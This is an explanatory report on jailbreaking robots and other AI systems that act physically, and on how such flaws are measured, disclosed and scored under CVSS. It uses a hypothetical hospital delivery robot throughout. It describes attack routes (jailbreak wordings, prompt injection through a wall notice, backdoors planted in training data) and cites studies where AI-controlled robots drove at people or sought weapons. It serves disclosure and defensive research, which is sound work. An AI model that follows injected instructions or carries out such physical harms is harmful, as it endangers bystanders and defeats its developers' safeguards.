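# Scoring and disclosing jailbreaks of robots and other AI systems that act physically

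## How robots are jailbroken and how software flaws are normally handled

A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model do what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Jailbreaking a chatbot produces text, such as an answer to a question the model should have turned down. Robot makers now use the same kinds of model to control embodied AI systems, which are machines such as robots, vehicles and drones whose physical actions an AI model at least partly chooses. Jailbreaking one of these systems can produce a physical movement. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), an early study of the problem, tested three robots controlled by large language models. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports that the attacks got robots to block emergency exits, look for weapons and drive into people.

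Whoever finds such a flaw has to decide how serious it is, whom to tell, and when to make it public. In software security, the usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw and the public learns of it after an agreed period. This practice was developed for bugs in ordinary programs. Judging how well it suits robots requires knowing how a model controls a machine and how disclosure works for ordinary bugs.

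### How a model steers a machine

In the older of two common arrangements, a language model acts as planner. The robot has a library of ready-made skills, such as going to a named place or grasping a named object, and the model turns a request into a sequence of these skills. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who asks for a bottle of water from the kitchen. The model writes a short program (go to the kitchen, grab the bottle, and so on), and conventional robot software, not the model, controls the motors to carry out each line.

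The newer arrangement is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, which turns images and words directly into movements. According to the model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model takes in text, camera images and the robot's own readings of its body's position, and outputs "robot actions as numerical values". Developers usually make a VLA by taking a model that already handles pictures and language and training it further on recordings of robots at work. RT-2, an early VLA, produced movements as tokens, the same units a language model uses to write words.

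Current products often combine a reasoning model with a vision-language-action model (VLA). *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced one such family, Gemini Robotics 2, in July. Its reasoning model talks with people, watches the room and breaks the task into steps, and a VLA performs them. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes how outside developers can connect the reasoning model to a VLA or a navigation system by declaring it as a "tool" for the model to call. The firm that combines the model and robot body into a working product is the integrator, and it may be neither the model's developer nor the robot's manufacturer.

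### Where a refusal can happen

A harmful instruction can fail at several points before it reaches the motors, and these points differ a good deal in what they can detect.

The first is the model itself. Developers train language models to decline certain requests, and a planner built on such a model inherits this behavior. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its robot reasoning model complies with the company's content policies about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model. But those policies concern harmful content, and harmful movement is harder to define. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* points out that the same command to walk forward is harmful if a person is in the way and harmless otherwise.

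With VLAs there may be no refusal to bypass. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026) reports tests of two VLAs that put out only actions, so they had no way to say no. One of them completed kitchen tasks just as often when the instruction gave a harmful reason. This reflects how developers have trained these models so far, and it may change. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) describes a training method that made a VLA abandon forbidden tasks in most simulated trials without dropping what it held. It also reports that, with other methods, several models that would not begin a forbidden task still finished it when they took over partway through.

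An integrator can put filters around the model. One kind checks the instruction before it reaches the model. Another checks the plan before the robot acts on it. RoboGuard, the system in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), derives safety rules from the robot's surroundings, then builds a plan that follows them. Filters that check only the wording can miss harmful intent that is implied. Those that Karne and Balaji tested caught nearly every request that stated its harmful purpose, but at most 6 per cent of requests that only implied one. Human readers spotted the intent in 82 per cent of the implied requests.

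The last component is the robot's own controller, which limits speed, force and joint movement and avoids collisions. It processes no language, so it cannot be manipulated with words, but it also cannot take the purpose of a movement into account. As Kim and colleagues observe, a controller can keep an arm from hitting someone but cannot recognize when handing over a knife is dangerous. *From bits to atoms*, a survey of robot safety by Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), calls the physical layer of sensors and actuators the last line of defence against physical harm.

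Google DeepMind recommends combining a reasoning model to judge meaning, low-level controllers for collision-free motion and force, and safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. Gemini's reasoning model can stop a robot when someone comes too close, but this is a learned behaviour, and Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that such a stop is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Because the model has to trigger it, the stop shares the model's weaknesses, unlike a separate circuit that cuts the motors. The same jailbreak of the same model may therefore be a nuisance on one robot and a danger to life on another, depending on which protections the integrator added outside the model.

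### Four kinds of flaw

"Flaw" is the broadest term used here. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. A flaw can exist before any harm has happened; once harm happens, the paper calls that an incident. Four kinds of flaw can all lead to the same robot driving towards the same person. The handiest way to tell them apart, taken from *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), is by where the attacker first gets in rather than by what the robot finally does. A hospital delivery robot can illustrate all four.

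A jailbreak attacks a robot through the instructions it is given. Suppose a delivery robot weighs 150 kg and its model has been told never to drive at people. Someone finds a wording that gets around this rule, and the robot drives at a person in 20 of 100 trials. This example, referred to here as the delivery robot case, uses an invented robot and invented numbers so that different scoring systems can be compared on the same jailbreak.

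In prompt injection, an attacker can manipulate a robot without conversing with it. The attacker leaves instructions in material that the model will read or perceive, such as a printed notice on a corridor wall, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The camera works and the model reads the notice correctly, but according to Liu and colleagues, the model wrongly treats text from its surroundings as a command. A retrieved document or a message from another robot could carry the same kind of instruction.

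A backdoor is planted before the robot reaches the hospital. In Feng and colleagues' example, an attacker slips a doctored recording of a movement into the developer's training data. The trained model behaves normally until a particular scene appears on camera, and then it does what the attacker chose. A tester who does not know the trigger could drive the robot around the wards for weeks without noticing anything wrong.

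The fourth kind, an ordinary software bug, requires no AI model. A real example involves the TUG, an Aethon robot that carries medicines, meals and laboratory samples around hospitals. *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*, an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes a server that let anyone who could reach it over the network take control of the robots without logging in.

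Attackers can combine these kinds of attack. Feng and colleagues note that a prompt injection might trigger a backdoor. But the disclosure process took shape around only the last kind, and in the TUG server case it worked about as well as it ever does.

### The life of an ordinary bug

The usual roles in disclosing a software flaw come from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Its staff have coordinated such disclosures since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. A finder discovers the flaw, and a reporter, often the same person, tells the vendor, which makes or maintains the product. A coordinator may help the two sides deal with each other. The deployer, or user, has to install the remedy.

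Cynerio, a health care security company, found the TUG flaws. According to CyberScoop's *Hospital hallway robots get patches for potentially serious bugs*, a Cynerio researcher was auditing a customer hospital in December 2021 and noticed odd network traffic that seemed to involve the lift and door sensors. The traffic led to an open port and then to a web portal with maps of the hospital and pictures of what the robots were seeing. Cynerio reported five flaws through CISA, which acted as coordinator, and worked with Aethon from January 2022 onward.

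The next step is **confirmation**. In CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, the vendor and the coordinator each check that the report is accurate and decide how urgent it is compared with their other reports, before any work on a remedy begins.

Each confirmed flaw gets a public **identifier**, called a CVE, so that everyone can tell which flaw is meant. An organization authorized to assign CVEs is called a CNA. Many vendors are CNAs for their own products. If the vendor is not one, a CNA with a wider remit can assign the number, and MITRE, a US non-profit, serves as a CNA of last resort. CISA assigned the numbers for the TUG flaws itself. On 24 March 2022, it reserved CVE-2022-1070 for the missing login.

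The flaw also gets a **severity score**, which measures how bad it is, not how likely anyone is to use it. The usual scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. CISA gave the missing login 9.8 and the other four flaws between 7.6 and 8.2. However, the official record for the missing login, the CVE Program's *CVE-2022-1070* (2022), lists a score of 8.2. The record's description and score both match a different entry in CISA's advisory, about access to stored credentials, so this looks like a copying error. The apparent error has stood for years, even though the case was well documented and everyone cooperated.

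During this time the flaws were under **embargo**, the period in which a reported flaw is kept secret so that the vendor can prepare a remedy before attackers learn about it. This embargo lasted about three months. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) list an embargo among the common elements of a disclosure policy but leave its length to the parties.

Aethon's patch was Version 24 of the server software. Cynerio says that the robot fleets at every customer hospital received several patches. Industrial Cyber's *Cynerio detects JekyllBot:5 vulnerabilities in Aethon TUG smart autonomous robots* reports that one of them involved replacing firmware and updating an operating system. Aethon also checked every site for working firewalls.

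On 12 April 2022 CISA published its advisory. It names the product and the affected versions, describes each flaw with its number and score, credits the two Cynerio researchers, and advises users to keep such systems off the open internet and behind firewalls. A day later the US health department's cybersecurity centre, HC3, passed the warning on to hospitals in its *ICS Advisory* (2022). Neither Cynerio nor Aethon knew of any attacker who had used the flaws.

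### What the process takes for granted

It went smoothly, and the companies and CISA deserve credit for that. The nature of the bug helped as well, in three respects.

One is that the flaw reproduced reliably. To confirm a missing login, an engineer connects to the server and checks whether it accepts commands. One attempt is usually enough. In the delivery robot case, an engineer who repeats the attack five times has about a one-in-three chance of seeing nothing happen (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, if the trials are independent), and might in good faith close the report as mistaken. The models' outputs vary from run to run, as do physical conditions such as lighting and viewing angle. Liu and colleagues point out that in continuous control, a small deviation at one step changes what the robot sees at the next, so differences can grow.

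The process also relies on a patch to remove the flaw. CERT/CC describes the remedy as "ideally a software patch", though it allows for other mechanisms, and Aethon could tell its customers that every version before 24 was vulnerable. A model's developer can rarely name such a cutoff. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank, explains that this is because a model learns from examples which requests to answer and which to refuse, and no model generalises perfectly from its examples, so some inputs will always get the wrong response. Developers can make those inputs much harder to find. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that 1,700 hours of attempts on its defences had produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many different requests, though they had produced narrower ones. Three months later the UK AI Security Institute took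 six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

A jailbreak may not qualify for a CVE number. Under the CVE Program's rules, getting past "inherently imperfect detection" should not normally count as a vulnerability unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A vendor could argue that refusal training and text filters are imperfect detection in this sense. By contrast, a CNA may treat backdoors as vulnerabilities.

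Finally, the process is designed for flaws that mainly damage data or a service. The CVE Program defines a vulnerability by its negative impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability: someone reads what they should not, alters it, or stops the system from working. Aethon, whose robots share corridors with patients, showed the same focus on data when it reassured CyberScoop that its system "does not interact with any sensitive data". A collision can be classed as a loss of integrity in the robot's commands, but that describes what happened to the software and leaves out the person who was hit. A hospital can restore lost records from a backup, but it has no equivalent for a patient whom a 150 kg robot has knocked down. How badly the patient is hurt depends on the robot's weight and speed and on who happened to be in the corridor, none of which is a property of the code.

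## Measuring a flaw that works only some of the time

A jailbreak may work in some trials and fail in others, so anyone reporting one needs to say how often it works. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result under stated test conditions.

A success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, but researchers count these so differently that their rates often cannot be compared. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken some common comparisons to a drug trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. They argue that a success rate estimates an underlying probability. That probability has a definite meaning only once the tester has specified what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacks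 pursue, and what knowledge and resources the attacker has. A robot maker also needs these details so that its engineers can repeat the test and expect roughly the same rate.

### Who decides that an attack worked

Chatbot testers produce too many answers to read, so they usually have software judge them. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests, and judged the results in three ways. Under keyword matching, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, an attack that relied on translation worked in 96.0 per cent of cases. When a language model checked whether the answers were specific and convincing, the same attack's success rate was 2.7 per cent. The researchers also read 50 of the answers themselves and found that 31 only translated the request back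 into English, neither refusing nor helping.

Even a carefully built automated judge makes mistakes. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, compared its judge with human verdicts on 600 responses (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The judge wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6 per cent of the successful ones. In a second, blind review of the 84 responses on which the human and the judge had disagreed, reviewers overturned the human verdict on 18.

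False alarms add up when a tester collects many answers and counts the attack as successful if any one of them passes. With ten harmless answers and a false-alarm rate of 2.3 per cent, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.977¹⁰, or about 21 per cent, if the errors are independent.

A robot's actions can be observed directly, but many tests stop before the robot acts. The model may agree in words, write a harmful plan, or actually move the machine. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) explains that a harmful plan can be carried out only if it consists of commands that the robot's software accepts and its body can perform.

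An agent may carry out far fewer tasks than it plans. In *AGENTSAFE*, Liu, Ying and colleagues (2025) counted refusals, complete plans and executed plans separately in a household simulator. When told to harm a person, an agent built on Gemini 2.0 Flash produced a complete plan for 63 per cent of the instructions and carried out 0.2 per cent. The low execution rate is not reliable evidence of safety. The same agent carried out 70 per cent of harmless instructions, and the paper notes that a plan can fail because the simulator does not support an action, so the low rate may partly reflect the simulator's limits. An agent can also appear safe because it lacks skill. One built on GLM-4V-9B planned 92 per cent of the harmless chores but completed fewer than 5 per cent.

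Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation*, made the same distinction on a real robot arm controlled through GPT-4o. The attack got 18 of 20 harmful instructions past the safeguards (90 per cent), and the arm carried out 12 of those 18 (67 per cent), so the whole attack succeeded for 60 per cent of the instructions. They call the 90 per cent figure the "attack success rate", whereas the definition used here gives 60 per cent.

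Even the 60 per cent figure depends on the set-up. For safety, the researchers used a toy in place of a person and water in place of a toxic liquid. They also gave the model the coordinates of objects so that errors in locating them would not affect the results. A robot that had to find its target might do worse. However, the arm's built-in limits on speed, acceleration and joint angles were active throughout, and 12 of the 20 tasks still went ahead.

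### Versions, settings and second chances

Nguyen and colleagues ran Llama 2, a model from 2023, at their software's default temperature, a setting that controls how much a language model's answers vary from run to run. When they made each of 50 requests once, without a jailbreak, the model gave no harmful answers. When they made each request 100 times, still without a jailbreak, keyword matching scored every request as a success and the language-model judge scored half as successes, although some of the answers were incoherent or off the subject.

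The number of tries can also change which attack looks worse. On another model, Nguyen and colleagues found that one attack led another by 32 percentage points. It trailed by 50 points after they changed how many answers each attack could collect and simplified the search that one of them used. They made both changes together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of tries.

A rate measured on one model version can be wrong for the next. Timm and colleagues tested Grok 4.3 with attacks assembled by an expert and found ten that worked across most of their biological weapons requests. They found none that did so on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four areas they tested, the newer model was about as easy to break as the old one, or easier.

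Outsiders may not even know which version they are testing. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, a University of Pennsylvania paper, concluded that the Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, probably ran GPT-3.5. The evidence was its release date and the robot's own answer when asked.

### What the robot tests found

That 2024 paper reported a 100 per cent success rate against three robots, a figure that still circulates. The three systems were Nvidia's Dolphins, a language model for self-driving cars; the Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot; and the Go2. The researchers tried seven harmful tasks five times each on every system, and their automated attack, RoboPAIR, succeeded in all 35 trials per system. Each trial allowed the attack up to ten rounds of revision, so one trial could include several attempts. Two human experts checked the results.

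"Success" also meant different things on different systems. On the Go2 it meant the robot physically performed the action, while on Dolphins it meant a written driving plan for a short video clip, and no vehicle moved.

Thirty-five out of 35 is strong evidence that these systems were easy to jailbreak, but it does not establish a rate of exactly 100 per cent. If the trials were independent, a true rate of about 90 per cent would also be compatible with the result. For any single task, with five successes in five trials, the true rate could be as low as 57 per cent. (Both figures are lower ends of 95 per cent Wilson intervals, a standard method for proportions.)

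An average success rate can mislead when results differ widely between tasks. In the comparison runs, plain requests with no jailbreak succeeded on Dolphins in 5 of 35 trials, or 14 per cent. Running a stop sign worked every time, and the other six tasks never worked.

Later studies have used larger samples, though mostly in simulation. Besides testing the robot arm, Huang and colleagues ran their main experiments in a simulator, with 187 instructions and eight language models. More than 80 per cent of the instructions got past the safeguards of every model. *JailWAM* (2026), also in simulation, attacked models that predict how a scene will change as well as choosing movements. It judges success by what the robot does and reports catastrophic outcomes separately from lesser failures of movement. This separation is useful for scoring, because a dropped cup and a crushed hand would count equally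 in a single rate.

Prompt injection experiments have the same measurement problems. In *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), the same injected text and the same model gave a success rate of 0.50 on one simulated task and 0.90 on another, with five runs for each combination tested. The simulator also let the robot slice an egg it had already broken, which made the legitimate task look more achievable than it would be in a real kitchen. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) ran each injection 100 times on each of five language models, in a system built on the common robot software ROS 2.

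The best-known recent demonstration has no published success rate that a scorer could use. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, a team called BT6 made a Unitree Go2 behave aggressively through its ordinary camera and microphone. The models were Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0. Antipov (2026) reports in the Russian news article *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* that the team compared the robot's behaviour before, during and after the injected instruction, but gives no number of trials. The demonstration establishes that a real robot with a recent model can be made to behave aggressively this way, but not how often the attack works.

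The success rate hardly matters for attacks that give lasting control of the machine, because the attacker needs to succeed only once. In a talk at a Chaos Computer Club congress, researchers described jailbreaking the AI agent on a Unitree humanoid robot with one sentence and using it to run their own code with full administrator rights.

*MuTRAP* (2025), from a group at Binghamton University in New York State, often appears alongside these results but belongs in a separate category. It tested a backdoor on several robot-planning models and demonstrated it on a real robot. A high success rate for a backdoor shows that the planted trigger works, but it doesn't measure how well an untampered model resists a jailbreak.

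According to the survey *SoK* (2026), current tests of attacks through instructions cover only particular tasks, platforms and simulated settings. Nobody can yet apply a published rate to a robot in a particular hospital, so someone has to test that robot.

### Twenty successes in 100 trials

In the delivery robot case, any logged-in member of staff can send the robot commands over the hospital network. A researcher with such a login saw the robot drive at a person in 20 of 100 trials, counting refusals and unfinished plans as failed attempts.

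The observed rate is 20 per cent, but another 100 trials would probably give a slightly different count. The 95 per cent Wilson interval runs from about 13 to 29 per cent. If the manufacturer repeats the test and sees 15 successes, that result does not contradict the researcher's.

An attacker need not stop after one try. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

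1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* at 20 per cent, this gives a 67 per cent chance of at least one success in five tries and an 89 per cent chance in ten. Across the interval for *p*, the five-try figure ranges from about 51 to 82 per cent. A manufacturer that says the attack fails four times out of five and a researcher who says it will probably work within five tries are both correct.

Now suppose the manufacturer changes something, retests 100 times and sees no successes. The true success rate could still be near 3 per cent. At that rate, 100 failures in a row would happen about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within about 23 tries. Under the statistical rule of three, the 95 per cent upper limit on the success rate is roughly 3/*n* after *n* trials without a success. The manufacturer would therefore need about 300 trials without a success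 to bring the limit down to 1 per cent.

### When tries are not independent

All these figures assume that each try is independent and has the same odds of success. There are good reasons to doubt this for robots. Suppose the researcher ran the 100 trials in ten corridors, ten in each. In two corridors the robot drove at the person every time, perhaps because of the lighting, and in the other eight it never did. The total is still 20 out of 100. But an attacker who picks a corridor at random and stays there has a 20 per cent chance of success, however many times they try. An attacker who moves to a new corridor after each failure has a 78 per cent chance of succeeding within five tries, and one who already knows which corridors work succeeds every time.

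The interval is also wrong. Ninety of the trials were repeats in the same ten corridors and added very little, so the researcher has in effect observed ten corridors, two of them dangerous. The interval for 2 out of 10 runs from about 6 to 51 per cent.

The same thing happens with wording and the model's settings. Chouldechova and colleagues measured single-try success for 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures. The average stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the distribution of success across prompts changed greatly. Repeated attempts can therefore raise the chance of success by very different amounts in two systems with the same average. Whenever the odds differ between situations, repeating the attack in one randomly chosen situation succeeds less often than the formula predicts from the average rate.

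An attacker who learns from failures can succeed more often than the formula predicts. If the robot remembers the conversation, earlier exchanges can also make it more or less likely to refuse later requests. Testers should therefore report results separately for each wording, place and software version, and state whether they restarted the robot between trials. A total such as 20 out of 100 isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

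A report of such a flaw should also describe what the robot does when an attack fails. Huang and colleagues assume that an attacker gets few tries against a robot because people can see what it does. This holds if the delivery robot lurches towards someone and then stops, since a nurse is likely to switch it off, so the figure to use is the 20 per cent chance of success on one attempt. If the robot declines the command, the only trace may be a line in a log and the attacker can try again, so the figures for five or ten attempts are more realistic.

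### Measuring the attacker's effort

A tester can measure what it costs to find an attack that works reliably, rather than how often a given attack works. Timm and colleagues did this for four chatbots in a July 2026 FAR.AI study. They counted an attack as a "universal jailbreak" if it succeeded on at least 75 per cent of the harmful requests in one area, such as chemical weapons or hacking. They randomly assembled 1,000 attacks from known techniques and tested them in stages, dropping the weak ones early.

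Their main cost figure is the average spent per universal jailbreak found, which was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they used the rule of three to estimate that finding one this way for either model, if one exists, would cost more than about $14,000.

A more detailed version models an attacker who needs only one universal jailbreak. The cost is roughly the price of a query times the number of candidate attacks the attacker must try times the number of queries used on each. The attacker first tries a candidate on 8 requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. The attacker then tests the remaining candidates on 103 requests, enough to be reasonably sure that an attack is reliable. A correction raises the estimated cost when the successful attacks are near-copies of each other, because they exploit the same weakness.

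This measure improves on a success rate by including the work of finding an attack. The 20 per cent in the delivery robot case does not show whether the researcher needed an afternoon or a year to find the wording. But the dollar amounts depend heavily on the method. For hacking requests to Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's own summary, gives a cost of $24, while the technical report gives $206 for an attacker who screens candidates first and $954 for one who does not. The ranking of the four models stayed the same under every change of assumptions the researchers tried, so the figures are better for comparing models than for predicting what a particular attacker would spend. FAR.AI also points out that the figures are based on an attacker that has its own tools.

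Time is another possible measure. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. Time is easier to grasp than a dollar estimate, but it depends on the testers' skill.

Dollars and hours don't transfer easily to robots as units of measurement. FAR.AI could send hundreds of thousands of prompts to a chatbot because each cost little and there were no bystanders. A robot has to be reset between trials, and someone on a ward may witness a failed attempt. Once someone has found the wording, a member of staff in the delivery robot case can send it for almost nothing. The chance of being caught deters that person, and neither unit measures it.

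## What CVSS does with a robot jailbreak

A manufacturer that accepts the researcher's result of 20 successes in 100 trials still has to say how serious the flaw is, usually with a CVSS score. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security response teams, owns CVSS but leaves the scoring to others, usually the organization that maintains the product.

CVSS version 3.1 uses a formula that people can calculate by hand. Version 4.0, which FIRST released in November 2023, replaced the formula with a ranking by experts and added values for human safety. The reasons for many of these changes are easiest to see in the version 3.1 formula.

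### The delivery robot in version 3.1

An analyst picks one answer for each of eight metrics. Four describe how the attacker gets in. In the delivery robot case, the attack vector is Network, because FIRST tells analysts to choose Network even when the attacker has to be on the organization's internal network. Attack complexity can be Low or High, and we assume Low for now. The privileges required are Low, since the attacker needs a staff login but no administrator rights. User interaction is None, because this metric covers only people who have to take part in compromising the system, which the person in the corridor does not.

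The fifth metric, scope, is Changed if the damage reaches components that a different "security authority" controls. Here the model and the wheels belong to one robot, so scope is Unchanged.

The last three metrics describe the damage. Confidentiality is None, because the attacker learns no secrets. Integrity is High, because the attacker can replace the robot's proper commands with dangerous ones. Availability is also High, on the reasoning that the robot stops delivering medicines while it drives at people and that the hospital will then take it off the wards.

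Analysts abbreviate all this to a line called a vector:

AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N/S:U/C:N/I:H/A:H

FIRST attaches a constant to each answer. Network is worth 0.85, low complexity 0.77, low privileges 0.62 and no user interaction 0.85. A High impact is worth 0.56 and an impact of None is worth 0. When scope is unchanged, the calculation runs as follows:

Impact sub-score = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A) = 1 − (1 × 0.44 × 0.44) = 0.8064

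Impact = 6.42 × 0.8064 = 5.177

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.835

Base score = 5.177 + 2.835 = 8.012, which FIRST's rule rounds up to 8.1

The formula caps the total at 10, and a score of 8.1 falls in the High band (7.0 to 8.9). Several of the answers are debatable, though, and changing any one of them changes the score considerably.

| One change to the vector | What could justify it | Score | Band |
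|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 8.1 | High |
| Attack complexity High | The attack fails four times in five | 6.8 | Medium |
| Availability None | Staff can still send the robot on deliveries | 6.5 | Medium |
| Privileges None | The robot takes spoken orders from anyone | 9.1 | Critical |
| Scope Changed | The model runs on another company's servers | 9.6 | Critical |
| Confidentiality High | The jailbreak also exposes all the robot's data | 8.8 | High |

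### Two values for reliability

Attack complexity is the only base metric that a success rate can affect. FIRST defines it as Low when an attacker "can expect repeatable success" and High when success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control, so that the attacker must put in measurable effort before expecting to succeed.

A jailbreak that works 20 times in 100 could be scored as either Low or High Attack Complexity. Four in five attempts fail for reasons the attacker does not control, which points to High. But if the attempts are independent, ten will probably be enough, and sending the same sentence ten times takes little effort, which points to Low. If a failed attempt gets the robot switched off, High looks right again. The specification doesn't settle which value to use, and the choice determines whether the hospital sees a severity of "High" or "Medium" at the top of the advisory.

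Within each value, the success rate makes no difference to the score. An analyst who puts every unreliable attack under High gives 6.8 both to a jailbreak that works half the time and to one that works once in 500 tries. This is awkward for a manufacturer that has made real progress. If new training cut the delivery robot's rate from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, patients would be a good deal safer, but the base score would still be 6.8.

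CVSS also ignores the work of finding the attack, because FIRST instructs analysts to assume that the attacker has already located the flaw. It therefore has no metric for an estimate of dollars per jailbreak, such as FAR.AI's. This is reasonable for a severity score, since a known wording takes little effort to reuse.

Version 3.1 does have a finer scale for reliability among its optional "temporal" metrics, which adjust the base score for factors that change over time. One of them, exploit code maturity, distinguishes attacks that work in every situation, those that work in most, and those that do not work in all. The last category multiplies the score by 0.94, which lowers the delivery robot's score from 8.1 to 7.7. Another metric, report confidence, multiplies the score by 0.92 when the nature of the vulnerability is uncertain. FIRST's example is an intermittent crash that analysts cannot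 reproduce. An engineer who failed to reproduce the jailbreak could choose that value.

### No place for the injured person

The three damage metrics focus on data and services, as the CVE Program does, so nothing in the vector reflects the robot's weight or speed. A robot vacuum cleaner that a logged-in user can jailbreak into driving into people's ankles gets the same eight answers as the hospital robot, and the same score of 8.1. Making the hospital robot ten times heavier would not change its score, but the score would rise to 8.8 if the jailbreak also exposed the robot's delivery records.

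FIRST's specification lists "life or property threatened" among the factors that organizations may want to weigh but that lie outside CVSS. Critics have objected to this omission for years. In 2021, Spring and colleagues criticized CVSS for failing to account for consequences to human life, for instance when analysts score flaws in medical devices.

### What version 4.0 changed

Version 4.0, set out in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), splits the old complexity metric in two. Attack complexity now covers only defences that the attacker has to get around, and excludes the time or number of attempts an attack takes. A new metric, attack requirements, covers conditions that affect whether the attack works but weren't put there as a defence. Its value is None or Present.

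One of the cases that FIRST lists under Present, the race condition, fits the delivery robot rather well. A race condition is a bug that an attacker can exploit only when events inside the program happen in the right order, so the attack, in FIRST's words, "may need to be launched multiple times against a single target". FIRST had timing bugs in mind, but its reason is that success depends on conditions the attacker doesn't fully control, which would include lighting or the randomness in a model's output. Version 4.0 therefore gives an analyst a better reason than version 3.1 did for lowering the score of an attack that works in 20 of 100 trials. The metric still has only two values, so an attack that works 1 per cent of the time gets the same value as one that works 50 per cent of the time.

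The narrower complexity metric creates a new difficulty, because it is unclear whether refusal training counts as a built-in defence. A strict reader could say it does and rate every jailbreak's complexity as High, since the request always fails without the special wording. Another could reply that the weak refusal is the flaw itself, so there is nothing further to get around. The choice has little effect on the score if the attack's requirements are rated Present. Version 4.0 sorts the combinations of complexity and requirements into only two levels, and such an attack is already in the lower one, so rating its complexity High as well can only shift the score slightly within that level.

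Instead of using Scope, the analyst now scores each kind of damage twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for "subsequent systems" downstream of it. A component that serves only one system counts as part of that system. A model trained for this one robot therefore belongs to the same system as the robot, and the hijacked wheels count as damage to the vulnerable system. If the robot instead uses a general-purpose model that also serves thousands of other customers, the model is a system of its own and the robot is downstream of it. The model's developer and the integrator could therefore score the same collision under different systems.

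FIRST also allows injury to a person to count in the downstream metrics, but only when an organization adjusts the score for its own environment, not in the base score. SecurityWeek quotes FIRST as calling the new safety values "a key enhancement" that extends CVSS to industrial equipment and connected devices. The two sets of safety values work very differently.

The manufacturer sets the supplemental safety metric, which, like all supplemental metrics, does not change the CVSS score. The metric is Present if someone could predictably suffer at least a "marginal" injury, which the safety standard IEC 61508 defines as a major injury to one or more people. It is Negligible if minor injuries are the worst outcome. The manufacturer may leave it blank, but FIRST warns that a blank does not mean the flaw is harmless.

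The organization that runs the robot sets the environmental safety value. If exploiting a flaw could predictably cause the same degree of injury, the hospital should set the downstream integrity or availability metric to Safety, a value that ranks above High. This does change the score. Version 4.0 has three levels of downstream damage, and only Safety reaches the top one, so the manufacturer's base score can't reflect that level however badly the robot could injure a patient.

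| Version 4.0 metric | Who fills it in | Changes the number? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack requirements | Manufacturer or other scorer | Yes |
| Damage to subsequent systems | Manufacturer or other scorer | Yes |
| Supplemental safety | Manufacturer, if it chooses | No |
| Environmental safety value | Hospital | Yes |
| Exploit maturity | Hospital | Yes |

Even the value that counts is coarse. A broken hip and several deaths both come out as Safety.

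Some of the changes don't help with jailbreaks. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*, a summary of the revision, notes that FIRST retired the report confidence metric, so an analyst can no longer record in the score that the maker failed to reproduce the flaw. Exploit maturity has replaced the code maturity metric. It depends on whether attack code is public and whether anyone has reported attacks, and no longer on how consistently the code works.

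### Would full use be enough?

A defender of CVSS could fairly object that the vacuum cleaner example uses only the base score, which FIRST never meant to stand alone. Even version 3.1 lets an organization rate how much it depends on a system's integrity and availability, with High meaning that a failure could be catastrophic for the organization or for individuals. The delivery robot and the vacuum cleaner have the same base vector, which scores 8.1. A hospital that chooses High for both ratings raises the robot's score to 8.8, while a vacuum cleaner owner who chooses Low for both reduces that device's score to 6.0.

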